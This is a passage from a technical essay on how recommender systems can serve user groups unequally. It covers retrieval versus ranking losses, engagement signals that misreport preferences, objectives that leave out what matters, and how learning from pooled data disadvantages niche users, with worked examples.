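| 0.30 | B | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0 |
| 0.20 | B | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0 |

The sum changes only when the site switches to job B, because that changes the predictions. The switch reduces the true gap to zero but raises the full bound from 0.82 to 0.86, so a company that chose its weights to minimise the bound would keep the gap.

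The bound also depends on the scale of the serving weights. Multiplying both weights by ten changes no ranking but raises the bound from 0.82 to about 8.5. Anyone using the theorem would first have to put the serving weights on the same scale as the true ones.

All these difficulties have one source. Serving weights affect users only by determining which advert they see, and once the advert is fixed, the weights have no further bearing on the gap. A bound on a group's shortfall can use this fact. Let $b$ be the best retrieved advert for the group and $s$ the advert that the site shows. Because the site gave $s$ at least as high a score as $b$, calibrated predictions guarantee that

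$$\text{shortfall}=\sum_k \alpha_k^*\,(f_k^{b}-f_k^{s})\;\le\;\sum_k (\alpha_k^*-\alpha_k)(f_k^{b}-f_k^{s})$$

For the smaller group, with serving weights of 0.68 and 0.32, the bound is 0.24 and the true shortfall is 0.10. The bound falls to 0.15 with equal weights and to zero with the group's own weights. It is loose too, but it gets smaller as the weights improve for the group.

### Theorem 3.3 and the limits of retrieval

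New weights cannot help the smaller group if retrieval drops job B. Hsu and colleagues prove more generally, in Theorem 3.3, that poor retrieval limits utility whatever the later stages do. Their measure of retrieval quality depends on how likely the retrieved items are to produce the outcomes, but not on how much the group values each one. In the theorem, the difference in retrieval quality between group 1 and the shared population bounds the difference in their utility.

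The proof has a gap. It derives an upper limit on utility for group 1 and another for the shared population, each from that population's retrieval quality. It then subtracts one limit from the other, as if both populations had reached their limits. But if one person has at most £50 and another has at most £40, the first may still have over £10 more than the second, because the second may have nothing.

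A small example shows that the result can fail. The numbering of the groups is arbitrary, so let group 1 now be the one that values a click at 0.2 and an application at 0.8. Retrieval finds group 1 an advert with click and application probabilities (1, 0), so all its members click but none apply. For the shared population it finds an advert with probabilities (0, 0.9), which nobody clicks but 90% apply to, perhaps by email. Group 1 has the higher retrieval quality because its click probability of 1 exceeds the shared population's application probability of 0.9. But by group 1's values, its own advert is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.20, while the shared population's advert is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

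Nobody seems to have published a reply to either theorem. Hsu and colleagues published a later version of the paper in 2025, and its abstract still offers "formal insights on the limitations of focusing solely on model-level fairness".

Each group's ceiling still holds, and a sound comparison between groups is also possible, using an identity from Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*. They measure what a user loses compared with the best item in the whole catalogue, and divide the loss between the two stages:

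$$\text{best on the site}-\text{shown}=(\text{best on the site}-\text{best retrieved})+(\text{best retrieved}-\text{shown})$$

Applying this to groups means measuring every item by the group's own true weights. Suppose the site also has job C, with its 10% chance of a click and 60% chance of an application. If the retrieval stage passes along only the two adverts with the most expected clicks, it keeps A and B and drops C.

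| | Best on the site | Best retrieved | Shown | Lost at retrieval | Lost at ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 0.50 (A) | 0.50 (A) | 0.50 (A) | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller group | 0.50 (C) | 0.30 (B) | 0.20 (A) | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The site has equally good jobs for both groups. Retrieval accounts for 0.20 of the gap and ranking for 0.10. An auditor who looked only at the retrieved adverts would find a shortfall of 0.10 and wrongly conclude that the site had nothing better than job B for the smaller group.

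These figures show where the loss occurs, but not how much each repair would recover. If engineers fixed retrieval but kept the serving weights at 0.68 and 0.32, job C would score 0.26 and job A 0.44, so everyone would still see job A. The whole loss of 0.30 would then occur at ranking. Correcting the weights for the smaller group without fixing retrieval would recover 0.10 of that group's loss, and doing both would recover all 0.30.

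Hron and colleagues found such interactions in experiments on artificial data and on Amazon product reviews. With a few retrieval models, each proposing one item, most of the loss occurred at retrieval. As they added more models, the loss at retrieval shrank and ranking became the main source. The ranking stage also determines which items users see and react to. The retrieval models learn from those reactions, so a change in one stage eventually alters the other.

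Part of the improvement came from having more candidates. About 10% of the items in the Amazon data were right for any given request, so ten random picks would include at least one right item about 65% of the time. One retrieval system could serve two groups unequally for the same reason. If only 1% of adverts suited a smaller group, ten random picks would include a suitable one less than 10% of the time. Real retrieval is far better than random, but it has to be more precise for people who have few suitable items.

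### Who loses at retrieval

The usual design makes such precision difficult. Retrieval systems, including X's, typically match items to users by comparing short lists of numbers called embeddings. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) proves that, for any fixed embedding length, some collections contain combinations of documents that no query can return together as the top results. The proof does not identify these combinations. *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems* (Ohsaka and Togashi, 2023) found that short embeddings favour popular items, ranking them further above niche ones. People with unusual tastes may lose much more from this than people with common tastes, who lose little.

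*RankGraph-2* (2026) reports the same tendency in tests at Meta. Without a correction for popularity, item embeddings leaned too far towards globally popular items, and recommendations were less well personalised for users in the "tail", whose interests or behaviour are less common. Generative recommenders, a newer type of system, also show this tendency. They produce an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence, and keep only the most probable beginnings at each step. According to *Generative Recommenders Forget the Long Tail* (2026), this search discards niche items early, and the same probabilities then lower the ranking of the niche items that remain. A correction made recommendations of niche items significantly more accurate on product and music data, without reducing overall accuracy.

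The clearest evidence that retrieval affects groups of users differently comes from live tests at Pinterest, a site where people save images. In *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests*, Fan, Deng and colleagues (2025) observed that when a single embedding represents all of a user's interests, the main ones tend to dominate. One user had saved images about food and education, but the top retrieved items included neither subject. The engineers replaced the single embedding with several, some based on groups of related items in the user's history and others on topics the user followed. They kept the existing ranking model and about the same number of candidates.

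The two kinds of embedding helped different groups of users most. Improving retrieval by followed topics raised the number of images saved from the home feed by 0.98% overall and by 3.04% among less active users (those who had saved four or fewer images in 28 days). Retrieval based on users' histories raised saves by 0.86% overall and by 1.23% among more active users, who have longer histories. On average, only 3.2% of the candidates found by the two methods overlapped. A company that added only the history-based method would have improved its average while helping active users most. However, saves are a form of engagement, so these tests do not measure how much utility either group gained.

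Improving retrieval does not always improve the final recommendations by as much. In *Representation Online Matters*, Silva, Juneja and colleagues (2023) changed Pinterest's systems to show a wider range of skin tones in fashion and beauty images. They measured the share of requests for which every range of skin tone appeared near the top. They note that users cannot see more variety than retrieval provides. But when they changed retrieval for related products, the measure rose by 8% among the candidates and by only about 1% in the recommendations, and they concluded that the ranking stage also needed adjusting. On the feed for new users, a change to retrieval raised the measure by 63%. Because the skin tones are those of people in the images rather than users, the experiments offer evidence about how the stages interact but not about which users benefit.

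Research on fairness to sellers has the same limitation, but one of its methods could be adapted for users. *Uncertainty Quantification for Fairness in Two-Stage Recommender Systems* (2022) warns that a retrieval stage that picks too few relevant items from small businesses leaves an "irrecoverably unfair" set of candidates. It proposes retrieving the smallest set that is statistically guaranteed to contain enough relevant items from each group of sellers. A job site could set a similar minimum for adverts that suit each group of users, if it knew what each group valued.

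### One advert, one visit, equal behaviour

Hsu and colleagues analyse a single visit in which the site shows one advert. Most sites show a list, which reduces the utility lost to wrong weights. Suppose the site shows both jobs A and B, and a job in second place is worth half as much because fewer people look at it. The smaller group gets 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 when job A comes first and 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 when job B does. Its shortfall is 0.05, half of what it was with one advert. Taturyan and colleagues define utility for lists in a similar way, giving less credit for items further down, although they count every interaction as equally valuable.

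Restricting the analysis to one visit leaves out the visit's later effects. A job seeker who finds nothing suitable may stop using the site, and the site will then have less data about people like them. The loss from one visit may therefore understate the harm.

The first line of the proof of Theorem 3.1 relies on the assumption of equal behaviour, so it fails if users with the same features behave differently in the two groups. Suppose that 5% of the larger group and 30% of the smaller group apply to job A when they see it. The site's prediction of 10% still matches the overall rate, because 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. But job A is worth 0.49 to the larger group and 0.36 to the smaller, so the gap is 0.13 instead of 0.30. If nothing has changed for job B, which is worth 0.30 to the smaller group, job A is the better choice for both groups and neither has a shortfall. An analyst who relied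 on the pooled predictions would report a shortfall of 0.10 that does not exist. Comparing predicted and actual application rates separately for each group would reveal the mistake.

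## How clicks, replies and viewing time misreport what people want

Hsu and colleagues give each group a fixed value for each outcome, so one more click is always worth the same to its members. But people click on some things out of interest and others out of habit, and the site records both the same way. Some of what they care about is never recorded. In either case, the outcomes themselves are misleading, and changing those values may not help.

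### Two selves and one feed

A party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps while hoping that someone will take it away. The host, who sees only the eating, might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that online platforms are often in the host's position. Their model assumes a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only what they do.

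Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the deliberate self decides whether to stay. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and its utility is the one that counts. Three numbers describe the content:

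- *value*, $\bar v$, is the average benefit of an item to the deliberate self;
- *span*, $q$, is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self still wants more;
- *moreishness*, $p$, is the probability that an item makes the impulsive self carry on.

Each item also costs the user $W$, the benefit of whatever else they could have done with the time. A session begins with a phase in which the deliberate self wants to be there. It lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each is worth $\bar v - W$. Then the deliberate self has had enough, but the user stays for as long as the items keep appealing to the impulsive self. This phase lasts $p/(1-p)$ items on average, and each one costs $W$ and brings no benefit. Expected utility $S$ and session length $T$ are therefore

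$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the expression for utility is negative, the user stays away and both are zero. With a value of 2, a span of 0.8 and a cost of 1, moreishness has these effects:

| Moreishness | Items wanted | Items not wanted | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
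| 0.75 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish (harder to stop consuming), a user's sessions would double in length, and then the user would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

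Longer sessions can also be a good sign. If the platform instead raised the span to 0.875 and kept moreishness at zero, sessions would last eight items and be worth 8, whereas an eight-item session in the table is worth 2. The platform cannot distinguish these cases by session length alone.

Content that grips people is often more enjoyable too, so moreish content is not always bad for them. If value rises with moreishness, utility can rise at first and then fall as content becomes more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content with the longest sessions can differ from the content that is best for users in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may have a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have done. If all content has about the same value and none is very moreish, maximising session length does little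 harm. For example, if every item had a value of 2 and a moreishness of at most 0.1, maximising session length would lower users' utility by at most 0.22 per session.

Users' behaviour can indicate how moreish a platform's content is. If a change lengthens sessions but people open the app less often, the content has probably become more moreish, because people decide deliberately whether to visit. If many users leave as soon as the app suggests a break, they had probably stayed longer than they wanted. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish of the two.

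### Two groups that differ only in impulsiveness

Kleinberg and colleagues note that the conflict between the two selves varies from person to person, but they do not compare groups. The following example applies their formulas to two groups, using invented numbers.

A video site can offer a calm feed or a lively one. The calm feed's videos have a value of 2 for everyone, and the lively feed's have a value of 2.2. The span is 0.8 for both feeds and for both groups of users, the steady and the impulsive. Nobody finds the calm feed moreish. The groups differ only in how the lively feed affects their impulsive selves, as its moreishness is 0.2 for the steady group and 0.75 for the impulsive group.

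| | Calm feed: length | Calm feed: utility | Lively feed: length | Lively feed: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady group | 5 | 5 | 5.25 | 5.75 |
| Impulsive group | 5 | 5 | 8 | 3 |

Switching to the lively feed lowers the impulsive group's utility by 2 and raises the steady group's by 0.75. Even if the site predicted all four session lengths perfectly, its staff would see both groups watch more after the switch and might well conclude that the impulsive group had gained most. If 80% of users are steady, average utility rises from 5 to 5.2, so even a company that could measure average utility would make the switch.

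In Hsu and colleagues' terms, a watched video is worth on average about 1.1 to the steady group and 0.375 to the impulsive group. But giving the impulsive group its own weight of 0.375 would not help, because any positive weight on viewing favours the feed with longer sessions. A negative weight would select the calm feed here, but it would also select a feed so dull that everyone left at once. The site needs to use a different outcome, such as whether users are glad afterwards that they watched.

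The evidence for this theoretical model is indirect. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media appeared no less happy, and in some cases happier. That would be expected if much use is unwanted, but the experiments did not measure moreishness. The model also assumes that users correctly judge how much an average visit will benefit them, and that using the site does not change their habits. Research on users with ADHD bears on the separate empirical question of whether impulsiveness differs enough between real groups to matter.

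### Films chosen in a hurry

Psychologists have found that people show more prejudice when they decide quickly. An algorithm that learns from quick decisions should therefore favour a user's own group more than the user would on reflection. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that test this prediction.

In their model, $u_s$ is how much the user would like post $s$, and $g_s$ is 1 if the post comes from someone outside the user's group and 0 otherwise. The probability that the user engages with the post is

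$$\Pr(c_s=1)=\frac{e^{\,u_s(1-b_f g_s)}}{1+e^{\,u_s(1-b_f g_s)}}$$

The bias $b_f$ is larger when people choose quickly ($f=1$) than when they choose slowly ($f=0$). If $u_s$ is 2 and the bias is 0.5, the user engages with 88% of posts from their own group and 73% of equally good posts from outsiders. An algorithm that ranks posts by predicted engagement will then put the outsiders' posts lower.

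The equation multiplies utility by the bias, which has the wrong effect when $u_s$ is negative, that is, when the user would engage with less than half of such posts. At $u_s=-2$, the same bias raises engagement with outsiders' posts from 12% to 27%, when it should lower it. People ignore most of what they scroll past, so $u_s$ is usually negative. Subtracting the bias from utility would fix the equation without changing the argument.

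In the first experiment, Agan and colleagues recruited 981 people in the United States. Each participant looked through recommendations for 42 films, shown three at a time, and picked four they would like to watch. The reviews were real, but the researchers randomly assigned them names that suggested the reviewer's race and gender. They counted a reviewer of the same race or gender as part of the participant's own group. About half of the participants had five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, while the rest had fifteen minutes and were told that this was plenty.

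The researchers then trained one algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unrushed ones, and had both rank films for the same set of other participants. A second experiment repeated the procedure with 753 white men, whose own group was easier to define.

| Advantage of own-group recommendations | Unrushed | Rushed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, people's choices | 0.9 or 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
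| Experiment 1, algorithm's ranking | 1.0 places | 2.7 places |
| Experiment 2, people's choices | 0.8 points | 0.5 points |
| Experiment 2, algorithm's ranking | 1.9 places | 3.3 places |

The points are percentage points in the chance of choosing a film. In the first experiment, that chance was about 18% for out-group recommendations. For unrushed choices, the paper reports 1.4 in the text but 0.9 in the regression table.

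The first experiment supports the theory well. The researchers assigned both the names and the time limits at random, so neither the films nor the participants' lasting preferences can explain why rushed people favoured their own group more. The second experiment doesn't confirm it. The gap in people's choices wasn't statistically significant whether or not they were rushed, and it was smaller when they were rushed.

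Agan and colleagues emphasise that the algorithms in the second experiment still favoured participants' own group, especially after training on rushed choices. They explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, which removes noise and reveals a small bias. In their simulation of 500 choices, the average p-value for a difference between groups was 0.12 in the raw clicks and 0.015 in the predicted clicks. But an algorithm can also learn a chance imbalance in its training data and apply it to every list, which would make the gap in rankings look precise even if the participants had no bias. Either way, users see a ranking that favours one group's recommendations, but the gap is weak evidence about what rushed people do.

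A third experiment, with 757 white men, tested how such a ranking affects later choices. When the films appeared in random order, participants favoured their own group's recommendations by less than one percentage point, which was not statistically significant. When the algorithm trained on rushed choices ordered the films, it put those recommendations about eight places higher, and the gap in choices grew to roughly four percentage points. If a platform trained its next algorithm on these choices, the bias could grow further.

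### Facebook's posts and friend suggestions

To see whether the same thing happens on a real platform, Agan and colleagues compared two Facebook algorithms. News Feed ranked posts, and People You May Know suggested new friends. Respondents to a survey of 300 people said they gave more thought to adding a friend than to reacting to a post, so the theory predicts more bias in News Feed.

Between March and October 2020, 662 Facebook users in the United States shared their screens with an interviewer on Zoom. They went through the first 60 posts in their feeds and rated those from people, rather than companies, on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely want to see). They rated 28,747 posts in all, and the interviewer noted the apparent race of each poster.

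News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own race 1.19 places higher than posts by people of other races that the user had rated equally (standard error 0.21). A post rated one standard deviation higher ranked 1.69 places higher. Own-race posts in the lowest quarter of ratings ranked about as high as other-race posts in the second-lowest quarter. The difference remained when the researchers excluded relatives.

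Users rated the two kinds of post almost identically on average. This rules out the explanation that the ratings were just a noisy measure of what people wanted, because random noise would not make News Feed appear to favour one group if users wanted both groups' posts equally.

For People You May Know, 436 of the users each went through 60 suggestions. Agan and colleagues detected no bias and could rule out an own-group advantage of more than 0.19 places.

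A repeat of the audit with about 200 users in India compared Hindus and Muslims. News Feed ranked posts by people of the user's own religion 1.11 places higher than equally rated posts by others (standard error 0.40). For friend suggestions, the estimated difference was about 0.2 places and not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out an advantage of 0.84 places.

The audits are good evidence that in 2020 News Feed's ranking departed from users' ratings in a way that favoured users' own group, but weaker evidence that quick decisions were the reason. As Agan and colleagues acknowledge, the News Feed and friend-suggestion algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them. The researchers also asked users how much they wanted to see each post, but only how familiar each suggested friend was. An algorithm could match users' familiarity ratings without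 bias and still depart from whom they want as friends.

They also report that members of the user's own group wrote 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten posts shown, and 59.9% of the posts users had recently reacted to or commented on. These percentages may not be comparable, so the apparent increase in bias at each step may not be real. By the paper's counts, own-group members wrote 60% of all the posts by people in the sample and about 63% of those in the first ten. The 50.5% therefore seems to include companies' posts in the total, while the 59.9% may not.

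The audits also do not show which users were worse off. They compared posts, and a user whose friends all belonged to the other group would lose nothing from a penalty that lowered all of those friends' posts equally. Users with friends in both groups have the most to lose.

### Were the ratings only polite?

People may in fact prefer posts by their own group but not admit it to an interviewer. If so, News Feed reflects their preferences correctly, and the ratings are wrong.

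Agan and colleagues reply that participants did not know the study was about race. When the researchers asked 50 participants what they thought its purpose was, none mentioned race or bias. To hide a preference, participants would also have had to keep track of their ratings for each group over 60 posts. And if politeness had distorted the ratings of posts, the researchers would expect it to have distorted the answers about suggested friends too.

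The answers about the study's purpose are good evidence because they make deliberate concealment unlikely. The running count is less persuasive, since someone could rate each out-group post slightly too generously without keeping a count, and might not notice doing it. The comparison with suggested friends is the weakest part of the reply, because people have little reason to be polite about whether they know somebody.

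The objection applies less to the first film experiment, which did not rely on stated preferences. Participants' own choices changed when they had to hurry, and politeness to an interviewer can't explain that. But the experiment concerned strangers' film recommendations, and the second experiment did not reproduce the effect. Ratings that Facebook users gave without an interviewer watching would be a more direct test.

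Some of the disagreement is about what a preference is. A person may scroll past a friend's post without thinking and still wish they had read it. Agan and colleagues use "preferences" for what people would choose on careful reflection, and accept that nobody can know someone's true preferences for certain. By that definition, a considered rating is better evidence than a click, even if a wish to be fair influenced it, because that wish is also part of what the person wants.

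### Working back from behaviour to preferences

In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use the term "inversion problem" for cases where the goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, but the data record only behaviour. They imagine a smart pantry that reorders whatever its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and used to keep a few small bags in the house. The pantry orders larger and larger bags because the owner finishes them all.

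More data would help an automated pantry predict what its owner will eat, but not what the owner wants to eat. Predicting several behaviours and balancing them, as platforms do with weighted sums, is not enough either if none of those behaviours measures the goal. Designers have to add some knowledge of how behaviour depends on preferences. Search engines have done this with modest success. Eye-tracking studies showed that people click on the top results partly because they are at the top, so engineers learned to give those clicks less weight.

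One approach to correcting bias against out-group posts is to compare quick behaviours with more deliberate ones. Agan and colleagues surveyed 576 adults about what they do on social media, streaming and shopping sites, and found large differences in how much thought people gave to different actions. These differences matter for a formula like TikTok's, which combines predicted likes, comments and viewing time, according to a *New York Times* report they cite. If out-group posts do worse on quick behaviours than on slow ones, the platform can use the difference to estimate the bias and correct for it.

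It is hard to know how far to correct clicks and comments for bias against out-group posts. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (fully deliberate) to 10 (fully automatic), clicks are at 8 and comments at 4. Suppose also that out-group posts get 8% fewer clicks and 5% fewer comments than equally wanted posts by the user's own group. A straight line through these points gives a bias of 2% for a fully deliberate choice, but the true relationship may be curved, in which case the bias could be zero or 4%. The data contain no fully deliberate choices, so the answer has to come from psychological theory. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues say that psychologists rarely state their theories precisely enough to provide it.

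Another approach is to ask a small sample of users what they want and learn for which kinds of content their behaviour differs from their answers. The platform can then adjust the ranking for everyone without relying on stated preferences alone. The correction may need to differ between groups. In one of the pantry examples, 50-year-old owners strongly regret eating more than a few Doritos in a week, but teenage athletes mind much less. A correction based on their average would restrict the athletes too much and the 50-year-olds too little.

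### Outcomes that the formula leaves out

Sometimes a site has no behaviour from which to infer what people want. In an appendix, Hsu and colleagues discuss factors that affect how good a job advert is for someone but that the site cannot observe, such as whether the person agrees with the company's mission. Designers also leave out some factors they could measure, to keep the formula simple. If one group cares more than another about an omitted factor, the omission hurts that group more.

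Suppose two groups both put a weight of 0.5 on clicks and 0.5 on applications, and the site uses these weights. One group, the idealists, also puts 0.5 on whether they believe in the company's mission.

| | Click | Application | Believes in the mission | Site's score | Utility, other users | Utility, idealists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job D | 50% | 20% | 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Job E | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

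The site shows everyone job D, which is right for the other users but leaves the idealists 0.20 worse off than job E would. No positive weights on clicks and applications would put job E first, because it does no better than job D on either. Calculating the bound in Theorem 3.1 from clicks and applications alone would give zero, since the two groups value each outcome equally and the site uses the correct weights. Hsu and colleagues recommend interviewing or surveying users and analysing the results separately for each group, to compare what people value with what the site measures.

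Leaving something that matters out of a system's objective can do more harm as the system gets better at optimising the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a system whose designers care about several attributes of the world but include only some in its objective. The attributes compete for limited resources, so increasing one eventually reduces another.

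One of their examples is a content platform. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and overall utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and space on the screen are limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder and more costly, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose to have the system maximise only revenue and engagement quality. With starting values chosen here for illustration, the system might pass through these stages:

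| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximises | Overall utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, overall utility would rise with the measured total, and the designers would be right to be pleased. But the measured total continues to rise after overall utility has begun to fall, so they couldn't tell from the system's own objective when to stop. Users who cared mostly about diversity and well-being would lose from the start, while those who cared mostly about engagement quality would gain throughout.

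Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a system settles into a stable state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were any higher, the system could lower it and use the freed resources to raise one it does measure. They also give conditions under which overall utility can fall below any level, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough. In the example, the damage is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. A fixed catalogue also limits the damage, because the recommender can lower an attribute only as far as the available items allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that designers change the objective periodically as they see which attributes are declining.

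### When tastes change

Even a platform that measured enjoyment perfectly could serve people badly if what it shows them now affects what they will enjoy later. Samsun Knight, an economist at the University of Toronto, models this in "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste" (*Journal of Cultural Economics*, 2026). In a summary of the article, *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Knight imagines that a recommendation algorithm had controlled how people discovered music in 1978. Listeners used to disco and funk would have skipped the early hip-hop records, and the algorithm would have stopped playing them before anyone learned to like them.

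In Knight's model, enjoyment of a musical style first rises with familiarity and then falls as the listener tires of it. High engagement may therefore mean that a song is good, or only that the listener already knows the style. Knight examines two ways a platform can go wrong. A short-sighted platform accounts for the effects of familiarity but looks only a few weeks or months ahead, while tastes take years to develop. A mistaken platform treats engagement as a fixed sign of quality and does not account for how its own recommendations have changed engagement.

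A platform with a mistaken model of its listeners may never detect the error, because its predictions are accurate as long as it keeps recommending items in the same way. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a pattern that Knight calls straddling. The platform plays a good item until the listener is sick of it, and plays a poor item just often enough to confirm that it is poor. It never detects that a rest would make the good item enjoyable again.

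In an invented example of short-sightedness, a listener has heard so much of a familiar style that each song now gives only 0.4 units of enjoyment. A new style gives 0.2 a song for the first ten songs and 0.8 after that, until the listener tires of it too. The first ten songs in the new style give 2 units less in total than the familiar style would, and each later song gives 0.4 more, so the listener is better off only after fifteen songs. A platform that tested the new style for twelve songs would reject it, even if it measured the enjoyment of every song accurately. If one group's eventual favourites are already familiar to its members and another group's are not, this platform will serve the second group worse.

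Knight's most surprising result is that less accurate predictions can make listeners better off. Mistakes sometimes give them a rest from their favourites, or enough of an unfamiliar style to start enjoying it. But a platform that makes too many mistakes loses the information it needs to recommend anything good. Knight checked the mathematics with simulations of 1,000 trials each but did not study real listeners, and no experiment can test whether hip-hop would have survived in the 1970s. The result is also a poor reason to build worse prediction models, because a platform that understood the problem could get the same benefit by deliberately playing unfamiliar music. Knight recommends that platforms do this and judge the results over a longer period.

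## How learning from pooled data favours the largest and most active groups

Knight's short-sighted platform stops recommending music that a listener would have come to love. The same short-sightedness can hurt people whose tastes never change. A platform has little data about a new user, so its best guess is whatever suited most earlier users. That works well for people with common tastes, but everyone else has to wait for good recommendations until the platform has enough data to show that their tastes differ, and it may have little reason to collect that data.

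### Popular and niche items

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a platform that shows each user two items per visit. The user picks one of them or does something else (the outside option). The platform records whether the user picked an item (engagement) but not how much they enjoyed it.

Every user gets an average utility of $V_P$ from a popular item and 0 from the outside option. A fraction $p$ of users love niche items and get $(1-p)/p$ from them, while everyone else gets −1. If 10% of users love niche items, for example, those users get 9. Each option's utility also varies at random around its average, and the user picks the best of the three. Under the paper's assumption about this variation, two items with average utilities $V_1$ and $V_2$ give

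$$\Pr(\text{engagement})=\frac{e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}}{1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{utility}]=\ln\left(1+e^{V_1}+e^{V_2}\right)$$

With $V_P = 1$ and 10% niche lovers, one visit looks like this:

| Items shown | User | Chance of picking an item | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two popular | Anyone | 84% | 1.86 |
| One popular, one niche | Niche lover | Almost 100% | 9.00 |
| One popular, one niche | Anyone else | 76% | 1.41 |

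The mixed pair raises a niche lover's utility by more than 7 but their engagement by only 16 percentage points, because engagement cannot exceed 100% and a pick counts once, however much the user enjoys the item. Averaged over all users, the mixed pair raises utility from 1.86 to 2.17 and lowers engagement from 84% to 78%. A platform that maximises engagement on the current visit will therefore show only popular items. It will never see anyone pick a niche item, so it cannot learn from its data who the niche lovers are.

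Besbes and colleagues prove that this can also happen when the platform gives weight to future visits. However much weight it gives them, showing only popular items maximises engagement if users who prefer niche items are rare enough.

### Testing each user's taste

A proposed policy called PEAR starts by showing every user one popular and one niche item. After each visit, it updates the probability that the user is a niche lover. It switches to two popular items if that probability falls below $p$, the share of niche lovers among all users. One visit is usually enough to tell whether a user is a niche lover, because niche lovers almost always pick the niche item and other users pick it only 9% of the time.

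The following table compares PEAR with showing only popular items, for $V_P = 1$ and a very small share of niche lovers. Patience is given as a rough number of visits, converted from the discount factor used in the paper.

| How far ahead the platform looks | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| This visit only | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| About 10 visits | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| About 100 visits | −0.12% | +53.4% |
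| About 1,000 visits | −0.011% | +53.7% |

The platform tests each user with a niche item only once or twice, while users who like niche items benefit on every later visit. The test loses few picks because the platform shows two items, so someone who dislikes the niche one can still pick the popular one. If the platform could show only one item, testing a user who dislikes niche items would cut the chance of a pick from 73% to 27%.

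The gain of over 50% depends on the strong assumption that the fewer niche lovers there are, the more each one values niche items. If they make up 0.1% of users, each gets a utility of 999 from a niche item. Their gain, averaged over all users, therefore stays at about 1 per visit however few they are. Suppose instead that 0.5% of users love niche items and get a utility of 3 from each. The mixed pair would raise each niche lover's utility by 70%, but it would raise the average over all users by only about 0.35%, before subtracting the utility lost to testing. A company that tracked average utility would hardly notice a change that small.

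By the paper's formulas, a platform that looks 100 visits ahead gains engagement from testing, and so has reason to serve niche lovers, if they make up more than about 0.6% of users. Engagement and utility therefore conflict mainly when the platform is short-sighted or the minority is tiny.

DICE is a simpler policy than PEAR because the platform does not have to know in advance how many users love niche items and how much. It shows every user mixed pairs for a fixed number of visits, then only the type that the user picked more often. In simulations with a more gradual range of tastes, DICE greatly increased utility when a few users valued niche items very highly, and a patient platform lost almost no engagement. Both policies assume that tastes are stable and that there is only one kind of niche item. A real platform has thousands of kinds and cannot test every user on each.

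### Guessing who belongs to the minority

A platform that wants only to serve its users well can still neglect a minority if its information about each user is unreliable. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies two groups of users that each like a different kind of content. Users get a utility of 1 if they see their own group's content and 0 if they see the other group's. The platform has a noisy signal of each user's group and shows the content that the user is more likely to prefer.

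Suppose that 20 of every 100 users belong to the minority, and that the signal is right 90% of the time for both groups. It labels 18 minority users and 8 majority users as minority. Most users with that label belong to the minority, so the platform shows them minority content, and both groups get the right content 90% of the time. If the signal is right only 75% of the time, it labels 15 minority users and 20 majority users as minority. Most users with the label now belong to the majority, so the platform does best by ignoring the signal and showing everyone majority content. Every majority user then gets the right content, but no minority user does. With these group sizes, the platform does best by ignoring the signal whenever its accuracy is below 80%.

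Haupt's main example uses a graded signal. The minority's signals centre on 0 and the majority's on 1, with the same standard deviation for both. With a 20% minority, his model gives these results:

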